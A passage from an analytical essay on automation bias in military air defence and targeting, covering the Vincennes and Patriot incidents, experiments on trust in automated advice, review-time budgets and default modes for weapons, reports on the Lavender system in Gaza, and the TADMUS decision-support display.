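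After the war, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. According to Hawley, the Army added oversight to the firing decision and began teaching trainees to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

Friendly fire remains a problem for modern air defences. U.S. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters on 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, so the defenders had good reason to expect hostile tracks. The announcement did not mention automation, and the cause was still under investigation when it was made, so more evidence is needed before counting the incident as another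 Patriot-style error.

### Experiments on following advice

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did much of the early work on automation bias in the 1990s. In one of their simulated flight experiments, some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. These participants missed events that the computer did not point out, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

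Their work with professional pilots comes closer to what happened on the Vincennes. Pilots in a simulator received a false message about an engine fire and shut the engine down, although the other indicators were normal. Many later remembered signs of a fire that the simulator had not shown, apparently because the message had led them to believe there was one. Neither study involved a decision to fire a weapon, and cockpits have changed a great deal since then.

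The most relevant recent experiment is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 experiment, which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries.

Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with some features hidden. They gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. People could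 then keep or change their answer.

Cadets changed their answer in 14% of the cases where they received advice, and the public did so in 23%. Elsewhere in the paper the researchers give 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference, but on either set of figures the cadets switched about 60% as often as the public. The description of the adviser affected the cadets more than the public. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group.

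Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are better calibrated than the public, meaning that their trust is closer to what the adviser deserves, and suggest that military training may be the reason. At least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are guessing should take advice from a well-tested system. The cadets needed it less, so their lower rate of switching does not necessarily mean they were less susceptible to a wrong label. Their greater response to the description of testing is better evidence of good calibration. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public had a great deal of exposure to AI in between.

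In the original nine-country survey, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If that holds for the military, a short introduction to AI could make some reviewers more likely to over-rely on it.

Neither survey tested a working AI model. Participants read a description of an "algorithm" on a screen, and the researchers chose whether its recommendation was right or wrong. A current model that can give fluent reasons might be more persuasive. More importantly, every participant answered before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer at a console usually sees the label first. The surveys' design was a good way to measure whether people change their minds, but it can't show how a label affects someone who has not yet decided.

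### When people ignore good advice

People also reject advice they should take, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the adviser is a machine. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs automated* (2015), participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They made little use of either. Among those who did use advice, participants who liked the automation better than the human adviser shifted towards it during the first half of the task, but the researchers found no such relationship later.

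According to the 1988 inquiry, the Aegis system on the Vincennes recorded the airliner's data correctly but did not identify it as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Ignoring good data is a different mistake from rejecting a good recommendation, and a designer who confused them might conclude that the crew should have trusted the machine's labels more.

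Under-reliance is dangerous in air defence because a reviewer who rejects a correct label may lose the ship. It also makes a reviewer's record hard to interpret. A reviewer who rejects every recommendation will never approve a wrong one, so an assessor who counts only wrongful approvals will find no errors.

### Telling reviewers how reliable the system is

One remedy is to tell people how often the machine is right. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Canada's defence research agency tested this with an identification aid for soldiers. A device on the soldier's rifle queries a transponder on the target's helmet. If the transponder replies, the target is a friend. If not, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed, as the Tornado's did.

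In their simulation, the researchers varied the aid's reliability and told only half the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far participants shifted their response criterion, β. Participants who were told the reliability adjusted β more appropriately than those who had to infer it. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small and participants were not under fire. The team also planned a field evaluation but dropped it because they could not find a military exercise with enough experimental control.

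People do not necessarily notice on their own how reliable a system is. In another experiment, 22 operators of unmanned aircraft used a target identification system that was either highly reliable or not, but their trust did not differ as expected. Reliance can also depend on how well people can see the target themselves. Participants in a virtual-reality study relied more on an automatic target-recognition aid when the target was far away. This greater reliance is reasonable if the aid handles distance better than the human eye, but dangerous if the aid and the operator depend on the same poor image.

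The accuracy figure that reviewers are given also matters. Suppose 500 harmless aircraft and five attackers pass a ship, and the system labels 98% of the harmless aircraft correctly and catches every attacker. It could fairly be described as "98% accurate", but only five of the 15 aircraft it labelled hostile are attackers. A reviewer who has heard "98%" will probably be far too confident in a hostile label, which is right only a third of the time. The useful figure is the share of hostile labels that are right under current conditions. It changes with the number of attackers, so it might be 5% or 90% at a different place or time of year.

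Better accuracy may increase over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved two hundred correct labels has learned that checking wastes time and has had almost no practice finding wrong ones.

### How much protection the reviewer adds

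The chance that a harmless track gets through both checks is:

P(wrong engagement) = P(wrong label) × P(reviewer passes it | wrong label)

The second term is the rate at which the reviewer approves mislabelled tracks after seeing the machine's label. It is easy to confuse with his average error rate.

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation. In each case 500 harmless tracks pass through the system.

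| Situation | Tracks wrongly labelled | Share the reviewer passes | Harmless tracks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer has no particular expectation | 2%, or 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Reviewer expects an attack | 2%, or 10 | 60% | 6 |
| More accurate system, more trusting reviewer | 1%, or 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
| System and reviewer both expect an attack | 4%, or 20 | 60% | 12 |

With no particular expectation, the reviewer stops nine of the ten wrong labels. When he expects an attack, he stops four, although the machine is no worse than before and he may believe he is checking just as carefully. An engineer could halve the system's errors and still see more wrongful approvals because the reviewer has come to trust it. In the last row, the expectation doubles the machine's errors and makes the reviewer six times as likely to miss each one, so twelve times as many wrong labels are approved.

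The machine's and the reviewer's errors can be correlated, meaning they tend to fall on the same tracks, even if the reviewer has no expectations. Suppose the machine and the reviewer, working separately, would each misjudge 10 of the 500 tracks. If their errors were unrelated, they would both misjudge the same track only 0.2 times on average. But the tracks a machine misjudges are often ones that anybody would misjudge, such as a silent aircraft that has left its airway and is descending towards the ship. If six of the ten tracks are the same, the two checks share thirty times as many errors as they would if the errors were unrelated.

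Adding another reviewer has the same limitation. If two people expecting an attack each pass 60% of wrong labels and judge independently, an average of 3.6 of the ten get through. If the second relies on what the first tells him, six still get through. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18, more than two people at the batteries and command centre were looking, and their confidence rose with each report.

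None of this means a reviewer should reject most recommendations. If five attackers were among the tracks and all were correctly labelled hostile, a reviewer who rejected 20% of hostile labels would let one through on average.

### When the AI has read the same briefing

The crew's expectation can get into an AI system in several ways. Its developers may have trained it on exercises in which aircraft from a certain airfield were nearly always attackers. If the officers who labelled the training examples tended to call ambiguous tracks hostile, the model will learn to do the same. A crew that receives a warning may change the threat settings so that the system labels tracks hostile on less evidence. Or the system may directly take in the same intelligence reports that its reviewer reads.

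A system may be right to include a warning in its estimate, but a reviewer who has also received the warning can then count it twice. Suppose the warning has raised his estimate of the chance that a track is hostile to 60%, and the system also displays 60%. If the sensors have so far provided nothing useful, the system's figure is based only on the warning. A reviewer who treats that figure as independent evidence will multiply his odds of 1.5 by another 1.5 and arrive at 69%, even though he has no new evidence. To avoid this, he would need to see the system's estimate from the sensors alone.

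To find out whether the crew's expectation is also built into a system, testers can replay recorded tracks whose identity is now certain, first with the settings and intelligence inputs of a quiet day, then with those of a day with a warning. If the share of harmless tracks labeled hostile rises from 2% to 4%, the expectation has doubled the rate of false hostile labels. Testers should also replay recorded attackers, since the lower threshold on the warning day may catch some that the system would otherwise miss. This comparison will not reveal a bias from the training data, because that bias is present on both days. To detect it, testers could change only the airfield that a track came from and see whether the label changes, or retrain the model without the suspect examples.

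The reviewers need a separate test in which only half of them receive the warning. Each would see some tracks with no label, some with a correct label and some with a wrong one, and the console would log which data they looked at before deciding. If warned reviewers approve engagements of harmless tracks even without a label, the warning caused the mistake. If unwarned reviewers make the mistake only when the label is wrong, they got the expectation from the machine.

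Wrong labels are rare, so testers would have to collect them deliberately. About 15 under each briefing would usually be enough to distinguish a pass rate of 10% from one of 60%, but distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200. At an error rate of 2%, a system would have to process about 10,000 harmless tracks to produce 200 wrong labels. Testers should use the system's own errors. Mislabeling ordinary airliners at random would be much quicker, but it would overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because most of those airliners would be easy to recognize, climbing steadily along an airway and transmitting a civil code.

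## Setting the time for review and the default when it runs out

A reviewer may catch nine out of ten wrong labels when she has a minute for each, but far fewer when she has fifteen seconds. She can't catch an error if the system fires while she is still looking at another track. Designers of a human check therefore have to work out how long the reviewer will actually have, and decide what the system does if she hasn't answered by then.

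### The review budget

The reviewer gets whatever time the other steps leave:

review time = time from detection to the last useful firing moment − machine processing − reporting − weapon delay

The last useful firing moment is the latest time a missile can leave the ship and still stop an attacker far enough away. Machine processing is the time the system needs to form a track and propose an identity. Reporting is the time it takes for that proposal and its evidence to reach the reviewer. Weapon delay is the time between the decision and the launch. On the Vincennes, the launch came 17 seconds after the captain turned his key.

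An aircraft closing at 385 knots, the speed of Flight 655 when the Vincennes fired, covers about 6.4 nautical miles a minute. If the ship detects it at 47 miles and the crew wants to launch a missile before it comes within 10, they have 346 seconds, the time the aircraft takes to cover the 37 miles between.

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second, first seen 15 nautical miles from the ship, arrives in about 93 seconds, but the crew has less time than that to respond. If the ship must hit the missile at least three nautical miles out, it must do so within 74 seconds of first seeing it. A defensive missile averaging 600 metres a second takes nine seconds to reach that point, so the crew must launch it within 65 seconds.

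The table assumes five seconds of processing and 20 of reporting in both cases.

| | Aircraft | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to last useful firing moment | 346 s | 65 s |
| Machine processing | −5 s | −5 s |
| Reporting | −20 s | −20 s |
| Weapon delay | −17 s | −17 s |
| Left for review | 304 s | 23 s |

The same 42 seconds of overhead took up an eighth of the first reviewer's time and almost two thirds of the second's. A captain may also want time to shoot again if the first missile misses, which Admiral Crowe called fire depth. If a second shot takes 20 seconds, the person reviewing the missile has three seconds left.

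Rogers had less time to decide than the aircraft example suggests. According to General Crist's review in the US Department of Defense report, seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire, longer than in the example because the airliner had only just taken off and was still slow. But Rogers knew of the track for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds, and Crist put his actual decision window at less than a minute. Getting the track and its altitude to him faster might have saved minutes, while a faster computer would have saved him a few seconds.

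The last useful moment to fire also depends on what attack the crew expects. Iran had Maverick missiles, which an aircraft could launch from up to 13 miles away, but an F-14 had to come within two miles to drop bombs. An officer who expects a Maverick and wants to fire before the aircraft is within 13 miles has five minutes and 18 seconds from detection. If he expects bombs and is content to fire when it is five miles away, he has six minutes and 33 seconds. A wrong expectation can therefore leave less time to discover the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

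More time does not help much if nobody uses it to check the evidence. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, which gained him more than a minute and a half, but he probably received the false reports of a descent during that time.

Crowe remarked that Aegis could not lengthen the captain's decision time, because a machine cannot alter distance. In the example, a captain who turns the ship directly away at 30 knots as soon as it detects the aircraft gains only 29 seconds. Fogarty proposed having airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the Gulf, which would have given crews a good reason to leave them alone without studying them.

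Crowe also explained why the Navy had sent an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf. The gravest threat was the Silkworm, an Iranian anti-ship missile that crews on shore could launch at a few minutes' notice, with a flight time he described as "a matter of seconds". The Vincennes practised against simulated Silkworms several times on its way there. It had been sent to deal with something like the case in the second column of the table, but it faced the case in the first. Habits suited to a 23-second review could be harmful in a five-minute one, though nobody has shown that this happened on the Vincennes.

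### Six recommendations at once

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation needs 120 seconds for six. If six of the missiles described above appeared together, they would hit the ship while she was still reviewing the fifth. She actually has only 23 seconds for review, enough to finish one. Reviewing all six in time would take six reviewers, each assigned one track. With six aircraft, one reviewer would have 304 seconds and could spend 50 seconds on each.

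Averages are misleading here because tracks arrive in bunches. If recommendations come at random and each takes the same time to review, the average wait before a review begins is:

average wait = (busy share × review time) / (2 × (1 − busy share))

The busy share, the fraction of her time that the reviewer spends reviewing, is two thirds when two recommendations arrive a minute and each takes 20 seconds to review. A new track then waits 20 seconds on average. At 2.7 recommendations a minute, the busy share rises to 90% and the average wait to 90 seconds. A staffing plan that keeps a reviewer this busy would therefore leave most missiles unreviewed.

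The calculation should also include the reviewer's other work. Rogers was also fighting gunboats, and Crist noted that Rogers's screen and selected track stayed on them.

A reviewer who can't get through the queue in time has to choose which tracks to review first, and her expectations will probably influence that choice. If she starts with the tracks that resemble the predicted attack, the unusual ones are left until last, and the default applies to any she doesn't reach.

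### What people do with less time

At George Mason University, Leonard Adelman and colleagues put three-person teams, each with a leader, under increasing time pressure. At first the teams kept up their performance by working faster, sending each other information without waiting for a request, and leaving some of it out. They could no longer compensate beyond a certain point, which differed from team to team. A crew tested only at a single comfortable pace may therefore seem to perform well even when it is close to its limit.

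It is less clear whether hurried people rely more on a machine. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved the combined result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that the advantage was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

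A hurried officer on a warship might do well to defer to a good system on what a distant pilot intends, because that is hard to work out. But he can easily read an altitude of 11,000 feet off a panel, so he gains little by deferring on that and loses a check that would have taken two seconds.

The rest of the evidence comes mostly from civilian work. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or a knife in an X-ray image. They uncovered the image bit by bit with a mouse, so the researchers could see how much they searched. With five seconds they detected fewer weapons, and when there was no weapon they searched less of the bag before deciding. An aid that was right 85% of the time made performance worse overall.

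The experiment also manipulated expectation. In each half, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People found those faster and more accurately than weapons elsewhere. Expectation saved time but made people worse at finding weapons in unexpected places. It presumably affects experienced air defence officers in the same way when they assess tracks.

Another pair of luggage experiments, with limits of 4.5 and nine seconds, suggests that the timing of the advice matters. When participants saw the machine's advice before inspecting the bag, time pressure harmed their decisions as much as it did without a machine. Time pressure did no measurable harm when they inspected the bag before seeing the advice. Neither experiment found any benefit from hurrying. Designers can use the second arrangement only where there is time for an independent look, as there is with aircraft but not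 with sea-skimming missiles.

The most recent result comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone went wrong by following the AI. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

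A common way to measure such influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a track is hostile, the machine estimates 80%, and she moves to 50%. She has moved halfway, so she gave the machine's estimate a weight of 0.5. This is sensible if the machine's judgement is as good as hers and independent of it, so a high weight is not necessarily a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues used a similar statistical model and found that the AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate, and for more when time was short. More experienced pathologists relied on it less. The 7% figure may be slightly inflated, because people who judge the same image two weeks apart sometimes change their answer even without AI advice.

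Rosbach and colleagues describe the earlier research on time pressure as mixed and think the effect may depend on the task, which seems right. The findings on accuracy are more consistent, with people doing worse in most of these experiments when they had less time. A clearer display may not fix this. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a machine's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. A display that explained more helped them in general but did not remove the harm from the shorter limit.

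None of these experiments put the participants in danger. The drone and vehicle tasks imitate military work without its consequences, and the pathologists faced no approaching threat while they examined images. The experiments are good evidence that review time affects the quality of review, but they are a poor basis for choosing a specific number of seconds for a combat information centre.

### Twenty seconds a target in Gaza

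In air defence the incoming weapon limits the time for review, but in other kinds of targeting people set the limit. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In the passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), a source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds checking that each target was male before authorising a bombing. In an account that UPI (2024) took from The Guardian, another officer also put the time at 20 seconds per target, with dozens of targets to get through.

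According to the same reporting, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 people, and the military knew the system was right about 90% of the time. Fortune said the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify their claims.

The Israeli military rejects this account. A spokesman quoted by UPI said that analysts must independently examine each target and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve it. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that Lavender selects targets autonomously or that its use breaks international law. The IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for an attack.

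The two sides disagree about whether analysts had to examine the underlying intelligence. The military's statement describes procedures but gives no figures for how long reviews took, so it doesn't settle whether some officers approved targets in 20 seconds despite the rules. Several anonymous officers may have described their own practice accurately even if others worked differently.

If the officers' account is right, the check was very weak. A system that is 90% accurate is wrong about ten of every 100 people it marks. Confirming that the target is male can catch only the women and girls among those ten.

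These reviewers did not have to decide before a missile arrived in 93 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the hurried reviews, if they happened, probably came from automation bias, tired analysts and pressure to approve many targets. Twenty analysts working ten hours a day could review a list of 37,000 names in about a day at 20 seconds each, or in about two months at 20 minutes each. Not everybody on the list became a target, but the choice between those rates depended on staffing and on how many targets commanders wanted. The speed of modern war doesn't justify a short review when a military can choose a longer one.

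### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be silent because she is undecided, is busy, or never saw the recommendation, and the system can't distinguish these cases. The effect of her silence depends on the mode and on the direction of the error, since an expectation can lead people to mistake an airliner for a fighter or, as on the Stark, an attacker for a harmless aircraft.

| Mode | Silence, with an airliner wrongly labelled hostile | Silence, with an attacker wrongly labelled harmless |
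|---|---|---|
| Approval | The system holds fire and the airliner survives | The system holds fire and the ship may be hit |
| Veto | The system fires on the airliner | The system has proposed no engagement, so it holds fire and the ship may be hit |
| Automatic fire within preset limits | The system fires if the airliner falls within the limits | The system holds fire if its limits exclude the attacker |

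Approval mode protects the airliner when the reviewer doesn't respond, but not when the reviewer expects an attack and approves the launch. It also fails to protect a ship from a correctly labelled attacker if the reviewer decides the label must be wrong and lets the time run out. Veto mode protects the ship in that last case because the system launches when time runs out. However, it also allows a wrong label to lead to a launch without any human mistake, if the reviewer is looking elsewhere.

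In one laboratory experiment, operators each managed four simulated armed drones with different amounts of automation. At the highest level, management by exception, the system went ahead unless the operator stepped in. This level gave the best results on several measures, so an evaluator who looked only at average performance would have chosen it, but it also led to more incidents in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

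There is a simple rule for the choice. When the label is hostile and the reviewer is silent, firing is the better default if:

(hostile labels that are right) / (hostile labels that are wrong) > (harm of shooting a harmless aircraft) / (harm of not shooting an attacker)

In the earlier example of a "98% accurate" system, five of the 15 hostile labels were right and ten were wrong, so the left side is 0.5. Firing by default would make sense only if letting an attacker through were more than twice as bad as shooting down an airliner. If 95 of 100 labels are right, as they might be for fast, low objects far from any airway, the left side is 19 and firing by default is much easier to justify. The estimated harm of holding fire should account for the ship's other defences, which may still stop the attacker.

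People who expect an attack will overestimate the left side, so it would be unwise to let them pick the default that morning, at least without figures from tests under similar conditions.

In the third mode, a commander authorises automatic fire in advance for a specified area, type of target and period, and normally gives no further input. All three limits matter. The control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights a week, or between ten and eleven an hour. If a tenth of them crossed the ship's area and the system mislabelled 2% of those as hostile, automatic fire against all hostile labels would hit an airliner about once every two days. Over ten minutes during a raid, the risk would be about one in 280.

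A limit on target type could reduce the risk much further. The missile in the example flies at 583 knots and an Airbus cruises at 450 to 460, so a rule that required targets to be flying low and faster than 550 knots would exclude nearly every airliner. The rule might not exclude a false track, like the one that may have led to the loss of the F/A-18.

In this mode, the commander's expectations cause errors in the limits he sets. A commander who is sure that the attack will come from the north may authorise fire across a northern sector that contains an airway. Nobody will be watching for that mistake six hours later, so someone else should check the limits against the airways and the timetable before they take effect. The limits should also expire unless the commander renews them.

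A ship can use different defaults at different ranges, requiring approval at long range, where there are minutes to spare, and firing automatically within the last few miles. The Vincennes had the equipment for this. Of its two close-range Phalanx guns, one was out of order on 3 July and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on. A captain who has less faith in his close-range defences has reason to fire earlier. Rogers did not list the broken gun among his reasons for firing, but a designer who wants reviewers to be more patient could start by making those defences reliable.

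### The same controls, two habits

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the controls of the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis. The two systems allow something close to a natural comparison because they offer nearly the same range of control, from manual identification to automatic engagement that a person can halt.

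The Army and Navy used these controls differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. The Navy preferred human decisions. It assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and trained them to expect equipment failures.

A disaster occurred under each approach, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that neither is safe in itself. That conclusion is fair, but the comparison can't show which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, with different traffic and threats, and nobody knows how many wrong engagements each approach prevented.

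In some of the 2003 Patriot incidents, according to the Georgetown comparison, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong track. The official default in that mode was to hold fire, but it gave no protection. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley as saying that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An assessor should therefore check how often reviewers say no, and to what, before relying on the mode stated in the manual.

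The Navy's practice also had a default, which applied to identifying contacts. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no IFF reply. If time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". On a ship that follows this rule, the weapons do not fire until a person agrees, but the crew assumes a contact is hostile when they lack the evidence to identify it. The Vincennes had worked the same way, with its standing label of "unknown, assumed enemy".

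There are two defaults to set, one for firing and one for identity. If the identity default is "hostile", a ship can shoot down an aircraft because its pilot didn't answer the radio, even if the captain has to approve every shot. Leaving an unidentified aircraft as "unknown" would be more honest. It would also force the crew to say what they are firing at, and they will sometimes lose the ship as a result.

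### Should the machine decide alone?

Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the information from his combat system, he "might not have engaged" the airliner. This is the best argument in the record for more automation. The system had recorded the flight correctly, and people introduced the errors. A computer acting on its own data would not have been affected by fear, the distraction of the gunboats, or a colleague's shouting.

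Laboratory results partly support the argument. In the two luggage experiments with time limits of 4.5 and nine seconds, people and machine together mostly did worse than the machine would have done alone. If a system is measurably better than its reviewers, their corrections will on balance make its decisions worse.

But Fogarty was describing a human captain with better information. His remark supports showing Rogers the altitude, but it is much weaker evidence of what Aegis would have done without him. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as Crowe told the US Department of Defense. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the system identified the aircraft as civilian, which conflicts with Crowe's account and makes the case for automation look stronger than it was. The system had accurate measurements of an aircraft that its operators had labelled "assumed enemy". Whether an automatic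 mode would have spared the aircraft depends on the rules people would have written beforehand. A rule to fire on any assumed enemy that came within ten miles and ignored warnings would have killed the same 290 people. A rule to hold fire on anything climbing with a civil code would have saved them, but an attacker who learned of it could have exploited it.

Some people on the Sides and one officer on the Vincennes were also right to have doubts that day. They had the same sort of training as the people who got it wrong, so removing people would have removed the correct doubts along with the mistakes. This argument for keeping people is weaker than it sounds, because none of the doubts stopped the missiles, and the captain of the Sides had less at stake.

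A current AI system could weigh the climb, the code and the late departure together and propose "airliner", which Aegis did not do. That would answer Crowe's objection about aircraft types, but not another of Fogarty's observations, that naval weapons can often react faster than sensors can evaluate a target. For a missile with 23 seconds left for review, a person adds little, and the case for confined automatic fire is strong. If an aircraft is five minutes away, the machine's speed adds almost nothing because the ship can wait, and a second judgement is worth having if the reviewer makes it from the altitude and the code before she sees the system's label.

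## Showing the reviewer the evidence for and against

The large screens on the Vincennes displayed the label "F-14" but not the aircraft's altitude, which appeared only on small text panels that didn't show whether it was rising or falling. One of the men who heard about a descent sat at a radar console with no altitude readout.

An operator who wants to work out a trend from such a panel has to select the track, read the altitude, remember it, select the track again later and subtract. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an officer who must recall that track 7022 was at 14,000 feet a minute ago to see that 10,000 feet now means a rapid descent. He may have looked at three or four other aircraft in that minute. They argue that the crew believed the airliner was descending because this history was missing. That is too definite, because many other explanations remain open. But a plot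 of altitude on a large screen would have helped with several of them. If an operator had mistaken a range for an altitude, or repeated what a colleague had said, everyone could have seen from the plot that he was wrong. The plot would have helped less if he had typed in the wrong track number, because it would then have shown another aircraft's history.

Admiral Crowe asked for something close to this in his review, published with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He and Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, had watched a partial reconstruction of the shootdown in a mock-up of the Aegis control room. To their "inexperienced eyes", the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the vital data on the large screen so that the captain and his main assistants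 did not have to keep looking from one display to another, and he proposed that the Navy look for a way to show "ascending" or "descending" there. He also wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm or reject important reports, such as a falling altitude, especially when they came just as the captain was about to fire. Carlucci announced that the Navy would modify the cruisers' displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

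The ship's crew had set one automatic alert for inbound aircraft 45 to 55 miles away and another for those 15 to 30 miles away, but the tapes show that no track triggered any alert during the engagement. None of the alerts that the U.S. Department of Defense lists depended on whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they could not have warned anyone that a report of a descent was wrong.

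### The TADMUS decision support system

Researchers in the TADMUS programme built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. It used data that a ship's combat system already had. Morrison and colleagues decided that the display should not filter the data heavily or make decisions for the officers.

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain this choice in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* by distinguishing two kinds of display. A command display tells the user what to do, such as "engage". A status display shows what is known about the situation, including the reasons for acting. An officer who receives only a command has to work out the reasons for it before he can check it. Officers who tried early versions of the prototype also said they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage.

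| Part | What it shows | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track profile | A plot of the aircraft's past altitude and range, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Forgetting earlier readings, or recalling a climb as a descent |
| Trend arrow | Whether altitude is rising, steady or falling | Having to work out the trend from separate numbers |
| Priority list and alerts | The most important tracks in order, with new alerts marked | Fixing on one track and missing another |
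| Response manager | Planned actions as bars along a range scale, with a marker for the aircraft's present range | Forgetting a warning or a defensive step, or taking it too late |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for whether each reading fits a typical threat | Matching the aircraft to the wrong type from memory |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an identity, missing data, and assumptions | Deciding on part of the evidence, or keeping a first idea regardless of what follows |

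The track profile replays an aircraft's history each time an officer selects that aircraft. Each bar in the response manager runs from the earliest to the latest range at which an action is useful, so an officer can see when he is about to lose the chance to send a warning. The designers included the response manager because most errors in the programme's baseline experiment had been omissions.

The basis for assessment panel is the part most directly aimed at expectancy bias. The system rates the track as a threat, a non-threat or unknown, and the panel shows the evidence for and against that rating and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. He can then call up another rating and see how the same data fit it. If he is considering "threat", one assumption might be that the aircraft is carrying a weapon, which could prompt him to send a friendly aircraft to look.

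Some experimental evidence supported this idea. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when their displays explicitly marked the positions of enemy units as uncertain. It was reasonable to hope that a list of missing data would do the same for naval officers. A weakness of the panel is that it opens with the system's own rating. An officer who reads "threat" first may explain away the contrary evidence, as officers in the studies of air-defence cues often did.

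### What the test found

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams in a simulated combat information centre. Each team worked through two practice scenarios and then four test scenarios, two with only the usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions that involved many aircraft in a short time, a good number of them highly ambiguous. The officers received an intelligence briefing before each run.

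At set moments, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. By the end there was no real difference, probably because the important tracks had become obvious. The early result is the useful one, because a crew that notices an aircraft four minutes earlier has four more minutes to identify it.

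The teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar.

The results for communication are less clear than the abstract suggests. There, Morrison and colleagues report significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. In the body of the paper, the significant drop is in messages that passed on sensor data, and the overall share of clarifying messages, about a fifth, did not differ. Within that fifth, officers using the prototype asked less often about speed and altitude, radar and IFF signals, and the identity of tracks. They asked slightly more often which track an order referred to, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers thought these officers had become more precise about track numbers and so noticed vague orders.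 If they were right, the extra questions were a good sign, because a reused track number may have contributed to the mistake on the Vincennes.

The drop in sensor messages only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published figures also suggest that the researchers treated the 32 runs as 16 independent pairs. Because only eight teams took part, this would make the result look more certain than it is.

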